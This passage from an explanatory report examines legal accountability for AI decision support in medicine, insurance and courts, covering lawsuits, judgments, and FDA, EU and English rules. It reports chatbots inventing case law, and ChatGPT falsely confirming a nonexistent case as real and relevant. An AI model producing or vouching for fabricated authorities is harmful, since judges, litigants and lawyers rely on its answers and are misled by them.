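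In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court upheld the ruling for the developer, HeartWise, on negligence but revived the widow's fraud claim against it, according to Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*. Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) gives only part of this outcome when it reports that the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. HeartWise's brochure said that its assessment eliminated "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". Sampson's mother testified that the family had discussed the company's website before deciding to go, and that she and her son believed the tests would either diagnose a heart condition or rule one out. The court found substantial evidence that Sampson had reasonably relied on HeartWise's claims about its program.

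The contract only partly protected HeartWise, because it could set out what the company and the clinic owed each other but couldn't cancel what the company had told patients. A developer that promises a diagnosis in its brochure may be held responsible for that promise, even if its licence calls the product a tool.

The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, because nobody had properly presented those claims to the trial court for a decision, so it didn't decide whether the doctors had been careless. The doctors don't look like liability sinks, though, because a licence that reserves medical judgment to doctors is a reason to expect them to exercise it, and these doctors could have opened the film. A clinician is in a weaker position if she has to use a product whose inputs she can't verify. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical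 Association called for laws that would protect physicians in such cases and hold developers, or the institutions that require the product, responsible.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

A document that names doctors as the decision-makers can also be used against a company. In 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer. Both patients had Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public health insurance for older Americans. The families allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny the patients care after they left hospital, overriding their doctors' judgment.

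The algorithm predicts how long a patient will need such care. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the algorithm's predictions, according to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances in federal*. An investigation by the health news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. UnitedHealth has said it uses the tool only as a guide. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

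The effect of a 1 per cent goal would depend on how managers applied it. If it applied to each patient, employees would have had almost no freedom to depart from the prediction, whatever their job descriptions said, because 1 per cent of a predicted 20-day stay is less than five hours. If it applied to the average across 100 such patients, they could have approved 20 extra days in total, enough to give four patients another five days each. To approve more, they would have had to shorten other patients' stays.

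In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that he allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. According to the families, the insurer's documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions, and didn't mention AI. On this theory, the families would need to show that the people named in the documents hadn't really made the decisions, but they may not need to prove that nH Predict was inaccurate.

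Human oversight is usually a promise a company makes to patients or regulators, and a patient harmed by its absence may struggle to find a law the company broke. In this case, the promise may be part of a contract the patient can enforce. An insurer could respond by giving its staff real authority or by rewriting its documents to mention the algorithm.

The case was still in its pretrial stages in August 2026. In March a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce at least some of the documents in six of the seven disputed categories, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. These include records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In May the US District Court for the District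 of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 14 September to submit expert evidence on class certification, which decides whether they can also sue on behalf of other patients. UnitedHealth then asked to add a new defence. The families objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), filed on 17 August, that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier.

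The company's records may show how often staff approved more days than nH Predict had forecast, and what happened to employees who did. Frequent agreement with the forecasts alone wouldn't prove the families' case, because staff might have chosen many of the same discharge dates without them. Federal inspectors found in June 2026 that UnitedHealthcare and two other insurers refused several kinds of post-hospital care more often than their peers, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge dismisses UnitedHealth’s defamation lawsuit against the Guardian*. The inspectors also flagged naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict. A high rate of denials wouldn't prove the families' case either, because a company can refuse too much care with or without an algorithm.

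### A South African judgment that cited a non-existent case

In *FJL v TGO*, a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge, who fills a judicial post temporarily, ruled against him and later ordered that the children stay at their school while the father tried to appeal. In that second judgment, the judge cited a nonexistent case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, in five paragraphs. He also gave wrong references for real cases and attributed passages from one judgment to another. In some places he recorded that the mother's junior lawyer had supplied the authorities, but the father's lawyers agreed that she hadn't supplied any of the incorrect ones.

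In *FJL v TGO* (2026), three judges of the High Court of South Africa heard the father's appeal and upheld the order on 31 July. Two of them found the order correct and declined to discuss AI. The third, Judge Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion distinguishing AI as an assistant from AI as a decision-maker. In her view, an AI assistant may summarise, research, edit and help with drafting, provided the judge verifies its output and remains responsible for the judgment. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the father had lost his constitutional right to a hearing before a court.

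She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it. She decided the matter afresh from real authorities and reached the same result.

Her distinction depends on verification, which a judge can't safely leave to another chatbot. ITWeb describes an earlier South African case, *Mavundla v MEC*, in which lawyers cited nine cases, only two of which existed. The judge typed one of the doubtful citations into ChatGPT and got a reply that falsely described the case as real and relevant. The judge made the lawyers' firm pay for the extra hearings and referred their conduct to the profession's regulator.

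Holding an acting judge to account is harder. Opperman thought it would be improper to ask the acting judge for an explanation in private, so he had not yet answered for the errors when she wrote. She found a prima facie case of professional misconduct, meaning enough evidence to require an answer, and considered whether the judges' disciplinary committee or the lawyers' regulator should hear it. South Africa's constitutional procedure for removing judges applies only to permanent judges. An acting judge who commits misconduct is usually just not reappointed, which leaves no public finding and lets him keep practising as a lawyer.

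India's Supreme Court had taken a stricter line earlier in July, in a ruling that Opperman quotes. It held that a decision based on invented AI-generated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not they affected the outcome. Under this rule, courts don't have to work out how much weight the material carried, which was the difficulty in *Loomis*, but the parties bear the consequences. If AI did invent the *Lubbe* case, the Indian rule would have required the court to set aside the order and send the dispute back, even though all three appeal judges thought the order was right. Two children would have been left unsure of their school.

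### Who accepted responsibility?

Another South African judge disclosed using AI without being asked. In *Absa Bank v Masina*, decided in August 2026, a man had fallen behind on payments for a Mercedes and claimed that the bank hadn't credited some of the payments he had made. Judge J Wentzel-Thompson asked ChatGPT to reconcile the payments, found that the bank had credited them, and ordered the man to return the car. The judgment states that ChatGPT produced the reconciliation and that the judge had "interrogated" it and was satisfied of its accuracy.

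The judge clearly accepted responsibility for the figures. But the parties disagreed about those payments, so this use came closer to deciding the case than a summary or an edit would have. Disclosure allows the man to check the calculation and appeal if it is wrong, but he would have been better off seeing it before the judge ruled.

Two US federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out errors in them. The judges explained what had happened only in October, in reply to questions from Senator Charles Grassley. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi wrote that a law clerk had used the AI system Perplexity to help with a draft. Both said the orders had gone out before the usual checks. Withdrawing an order corrects the mistake, but the parties also need to know how it happened, and here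 they learned that from the judges' letters to Grassley.

Responsibility is less clear in the Quebec case. In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported that a judge's decision cited case law that didn't exist, which raised suspicion that AI had produced it. Global News doesn't mention anyone accepting responsibility for the decision, but it reports that Quebec's courts later adopted guidelines that forbid judges from blaming the tool for an error.

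None of these judges could pass the blame to the software, but they differed in how much they explained. When a judge chose to disclose the use of AI, an explanation came promptly. In the other cases, an explanation depended on someone finding a mistake and having the standing to ask about it.

### Which disputes reach a court

Many disputes about decision support settle without a published ruling. If UnitedHealth settles, the public may never learn how freely its staff could depart from a prediction. Patients also rarely sue over a needless scan, so few cases show the harm done when doctors accept false alarms. Courts that do rule may decide on issues other than the software, as the Alabama court did when it revived the claims against Sampson's doctors on procedural grounds.

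Loomis had an argument to make on appeal because the judge mentioned the score aloud. If the judge had given it more weight but said nothing, Loomis would have had much less to challenge. A rule based on a judge's stated reasons can therefore encourage judges to leave the score out of them.

Invented citations are unusually easy to detect, since anyone with a law library can look for the case. Even so, *The right to a human judge*, by Webber Wentzel, observes that the father's lawyers found the errors in *FJL v TGO* and no court procedure did. The father was wealthy and had senior counsel, whereas a poorer litigant without a lawyer might never have checked. If a judge adopted a model's reasoning along with accurate citations, checking the references would not reveal it. Opperman found no reported case in Britain, Canada, Australia or the United States in which a judge had delegated the reasoning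 to AI, but few such cases would come to light even if they were common.

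## Laws and professional rules that assign responsibility

Statutes and professional rules can assign some responsibility before anything goes wrong, instead of leaving it all to the courts afterwards. They can specify who must test a system, who must check its output and who pays if it causes harm. Few countries have done this for medical AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* cites a World Health Organization survey of its European region, released in November 2025, in which only four countries reported having liability standards for AI errors.

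### The American test for software

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 determines which decision-support software the FDA regulates as a medical device. Software is exempt only if it meets all of the Act's conditions. It must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG, and it must make its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

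The last condition is close to a legal definition of a tool, but it depends on the developer's intent rather than on how doctors use the program. A program that displays its reasons and an instruction to check them could meet the condition even if most users accepted its suggestions without doing so.

The test also has little to do with how much a system influences a doctor's reasoning. Software that flags head CTs is a device because it analyses an image. A language model that reads typed notes and proposes a diagnosis and treatment plan might not be, if the doctor can review the basis for its recommendations. What counts as review is unclear, because a model's stated rationale may not describe the calculation behind its answer. The most workable reading is that the doctor needs enough evidence to reach the conclusion herself. On that reading, links to real guidelines would help her more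 than an accurate account of how the model works.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the exemption narrowly. It warned that clinicians are more prone to automation bias when software gives a single answer than when it lists options. It also treated alarms for emergencies such as sepsis as devices, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the basis for them. Hospitals nevertheless ran the Epic Sepsis Model as decision-support software without FDA clearance, and Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes that the model was subject only to the hospitals' own governance.

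The agency relaxed its interpretation in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the rest of the test. Software that offered only full-dose blood thinners for the invented patient with a small lung clot and a history of bleeding wouldn't qualify, because a doctor could reasonably choose any of several treatments. But the developer is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that only one is.

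### Prescriptions without a doctor's approval

Utah has gone beyond decision support. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the software can renew prescriptions in that class on its own.

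A run of 250 renewals is a modest test. If the doctors found no mistakes, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent, or 12 in 1,000. A rare but dangerous mistake, such as renewing a drug for someone whose kidneys have begun to fail, could easily not occur in the first 250.

Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the system. This makes an injured patient more likely to be paid, and an insurer that expects to pay has a reason to ask how well the software works. But somebody at the company, or in the state office that approved the pilot, would still have to explain to the patient why the software renewed the drug.

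### What American doctors want

The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies in June 2026 that describe AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. The policies also oppose letting software replace physician review when insurers decide what to cover, and call for audits whenever a model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. Another AMA announcement is titled *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*.

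In October the association addressed software that performs clinical functions itself. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes a non-binding framework under which a system gains clinical authority through evidence and can lose it if its performance falls. Under the framework, health care providers should assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. These criteria closely resemble the philosophers' conditions of control and knowledge, with authority added. A hospital that gave a radiologist 30 seconds per scan would therefore be accountable for bleeds the radiologist would have caught with more time.

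A separate liability framework later that month gave physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The association argues that physicians shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of the system's development and deployment is outside their control.

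*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Such a clause can make the buyer, such as a hospital, repay what the vendor loses in a lawsuit. If a jury ordered a vendor to pay a family $1 million, for example, the hospital might have to reimburse the vendor. Although publicly held liable, the vendor would lose nothing and have little reason to improve its product.

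NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the association's delegates went further on 9 November, seeking laws to protect physicians who don't use an AI tool or don't follow its recommendation. They also want the vendor, manufacturer or distributor of a defective product to be liable for it. Bettelheim adds that the protection would cover physicians who used a product as intended, and that the association wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

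This would ease the doctor's dilemma and reduce the legal pressure to accept flags. But its effect depends heavily on what "as intended" means. Vendors commonly state that a clinician must check the output. If checking is part of the intended use, a doctor who accepts a wrong answer without checking it loses her protection, even if automation bias led her to accept it. If checking isn't part of the intended use, the law would protect even a doctor who never opened the scan. A better rule would protect her only if she had no realistic chance to find the error.

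This request is in some tension with the association's account of the doctor's role. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes a framework the association wrote with the Digital Medicine Society, under which physicians are still ultimately responsible for making decisions that reflect patients' goals. The two positions are compatible if the doctor answers for her judgment and the vendor pays for a defective product, as with a faulty pacemaker. Those responsibilities are harder to separate when the product's output is a diagnosis, because the defect and the doctor's mistake may be the same wrong conclusion.

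Hospitals and device makers disagree about who should watch for faults after a sale. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the software, because its opacity makes flaws hard for a hospital to find. The FDA is weighing whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has urged the agency to keep its current approach to generative AI, and opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

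Neither the hospital nor the developer can monitor the tool alone, because only the hospital has the radiologists' final reports and only the developer can see that ten other hospitals had the same trouble. A rule could require the hospital to count false flags and missed findings each month and send the totals to the developer. A new FDA framework would cover only part of the problem, because the agency oversees medical devices, not all AI in health care.

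### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from an outside body. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes such software as high-risk if it uses AI. It also puts AI systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, in the high-risk category.

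The Act sets separate duties for the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, such as a hospital or court, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

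Awareness is a weak safeguard, since physicians in one trial still did worse when given wrong advice after 20 hours of training. Article 14 doesn't require a provider to measure how often overseers catch the system's errors. When a system identifies someone at a distance from their face or another bodily feature, the article normally requires two competent people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but it doesn't require this for a brain scan or a criminal sentence.

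Article 26, as Cognizant summarises it, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This last requirement addresses the problem more directly than a rule that only requires a human to be involved. A hospital whose staff risked dismissal for departing from a prediction would struggle to show that they had the necessary authority.

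The Act exempts some systems in sensitive fields, including the courts, from its high-risk category if they only improve the result of a completed human activity or only prepare for an assessment. A program that improves the wording of a judgment after the judge has written it could therefore avoid the high-risk duties, while one that proposed the outcome could not. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so an AI system that scored defendants would stay high-risk. It may be arguable whether a formula as simple as the PSA counts as AI. The Act also prohibits predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that someone will commit a crime.

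The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those in courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Under the Act, defendants will also have a right to explanation that most patients will lack. People affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems will be able to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes courts and emergency triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A patient whose bleed was missed may therefore have to rely on medical law for an explanation.

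### Compensation without proof of fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Head-CT software that a hospital bought in 2025 stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it, and an update can count as such a modification.

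A product is defective if it doesn't offer the safety that people are entitled to expect. Nobody can expect software to find every bleed, so a wrong output doesn't by itself prove a defect. A family would have a better case if the program missed more bleeds than its maker claimed, or if the maker knew it was weak at detecting bleeds along the falx and didn't disclose this. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, if the family shows that a defect is likely.

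If a defect and a radiologist's carelessness both contributed to a death, the maker still owes the family full compensation, though it may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. A maker also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, so a licence like HeartWise's, which left medical decisions to the clinic, would not protect a European developer from a patient's claim for a defective product. These rules discourage developers from using the doctor as a liability sink.

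The directive does little for criminal defendants. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not time spent in jail because of a mistaken score. National law, not the directive, governs claims that a doctor or hospital was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier to prove when AI was involved, but abandoned it in 2025.

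### The gap in English law

In England and Wales, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 sets similar rules for defective products. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors and other health professionals, argues that the Act leaves a gap because courts have held that software is not a "product" (Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*). Phillips adds that the question isn't entirely settled and that the Law Commission plans to review this area of law.

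The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, took a similar view in a draft statement on AI harms in early 2026. It reasoned that the Act would cover AI built into a product such as a smart fridge, but essentially not standalone AI. Oddly, this means that a patient harmed by a defect in a bleed-detection network may not need to prove carelessness if the manufacturer built the network into a CT scanner, but must do so if the hospital bought the same network separately and runs it on a server.

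The table shows how these rules apply when defective software fails to flag a thin bleed and a careless radiologist also misses it.

| Where it happens | Claim against the software's maker | Claim against the radiologist or hospital |
|---|---|---|
| EU, under the new directive | No need to prove carelessness, and the maker owes the full sum | Depends on national law |
| England, software built into the scanner | Probably no need to prove carelessness | Must prove negligence |
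| England, software bought separately | Probably must prove negligence | Must prove negligence |
| United States | Depends on the state's product liability law | Depends on the state's malpractice law |

Medical Protection sees the same no-win dilemma for doctors in English law. The danger is real but perhaps smaller than Medical Protection suggests. An English doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did and that opinion is logically defensible. Where experts disagree about how far to trust a system, a doctor might have such support whether she followed its recommendation or rejected it.

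Phillips explains that the Taskforce sees an advantage in negligence because a court can examine everyone who contributed to the harm. It could blame both a hospital that deployed a system irresponsibly and a manufacturer that made false claims about it. Phillips also suggests that somebody in the hospital's procurement team must owe doctors and patients a duty to assess the system and keep monitoring it. That would place legal responsibility closer to the people who had control. But a patient would have to identify those people and prove what they did wrong, with no body of past cases on medical AI as a guide. The supplier might also be abroad or insolvent.

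Professional bodies could make the law more predictable by issuing guidance, since courts consider it when deciding what a reasonable doctor would do. If the radiologists' professional body advised its members to read a scan before looking at the software's result, a hospital that gave them no time to do so would be easier to criticise in court.

### What judges may use AI for

Rules on judges' use of AI mostly depend on the task. The October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales accepts that AI can help summarise long texts, prepare presentations and write emails, but doesn't recommend it for legal analysis, or for research that turns up new material the judge can't verify independently. Judges are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name, much as under Quebec's rule against blaming the tool. However, they don't generally have to disclose the preparatory work behind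 a judgment.

Interim guidance issued to US federal courts in July 2025 leaves individual courts more room to set their own policies. It warns judges and their staff not to delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI, and tells them to verify its output.

In 2025, the High Court of the Indian state of Kerala adopted a policy that bars judges in its lower courts from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. They may use only approved tools for other work. Courts must record each use, including the name of the tool and how a person verified the output.

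UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) set out 15 principles, including human oversight and auditability, for judicial institutions and the people who work in them. They are not binding, but they recognise that a court which buys a system has its own duties. Those duties matter because an individual judge can check a citation but can't negotiate the contract that determines whether the vendor keeps a record of the output she received.

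These rules treat summarising as safer than reasoning, which is only partly right. Suppose an AI summary of a bail file leaves out that the defendant's sister has promised to drive him to court. The judge may write all her reasons herself and still jail him because of that omission. Rules that sort uses only by task also don't account for when the judge uses the system. A judge who asks for research after reaching a provisional view may be less exposed to this influence than one who asks for a summary before reading the file.

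The rules on disclosure matter more to the parties. Under the English guidance, a litigant might never learn that a summary left out his best argument. Kerala's records would at least give an appeals court something to examine, but they would help a litigant only if he could obtain them.

### Does a named reviewer secure accountability?

Most of these rules are based on the assumption that someone will be accountable if a named person reviews the output. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), where he surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, others required that officials remain free to depart from the software's advice, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

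Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight such policies require. They don't reliably notice when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides can add errors and bias. Green also argues that the policies cause harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm and lets the agency and the vendor blame the official who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

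The mammogram experiment supports the first part of his argument, although the Dane County trial shows that reviewers don't always defer. How well a person oversees a system depends on the task, but a general requirement of human oversight applies the same way to every task.

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan. Under this rule, New Jersey's courts would have had to defend the cell in their matrix that turns certain scores into "No Release Recommended" and show that judges can tell when that recommendation is wrong.

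A hospital could do something similar by adding old scans with wrong software results to its radiologists' practice sessions. If the radiologists caught 60 per cent of these errors and the software made 200 mistakes a year, about 80 would get past them, assuming that real mistakes were as easy to spot as those in the test. The hospital could use this estimate, which it could not get from the radiologists' signatures on every report, to decide whether it needed a second reader.

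Those who favor having a named person make the decision can reply that catching errors is only one of her jobs. A family or a defendant needs someone to question, and they can't learn what happened on a particular night from a public review held two years earlier. A judge's signature also identifies an order that a higher court can overturn. This reply is convincing, and Green's evidence doesn't refute it, because a person who is bad at spotting a machine's mistakes can still give an honest account of what she saw and why she agreed with it.

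A radiologist can explain why she read a bright line as membrane, but not why the hospital chose the software or doubled her caseload. If she alone is legally responsible, the patient's family can get her explanation, but nobody has to explain the hospital's decisions. The hospital should therefore name both the clinician who signed the report and a manager responsible for the choice of system, the staffing and the monitoring. Article 26 of the AI Act is a step towards this because it places duties on deployers, but it doesn't require a hospital to tell the patient who its overseer is.

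Courts can also examine whether a human reviewer really makes the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a German credit agency that argued it only supplied scores, while banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision under data protection law if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The ruling concerned credit, and criminal courts follow different data protection rules, but its reasoning would suit a matrix or an insurer's forecast because it depends on how the human reviewer uses the number. An agency that wanted to rely on human review would need records of when its staff departed from the score and what happened to those employees when they did.
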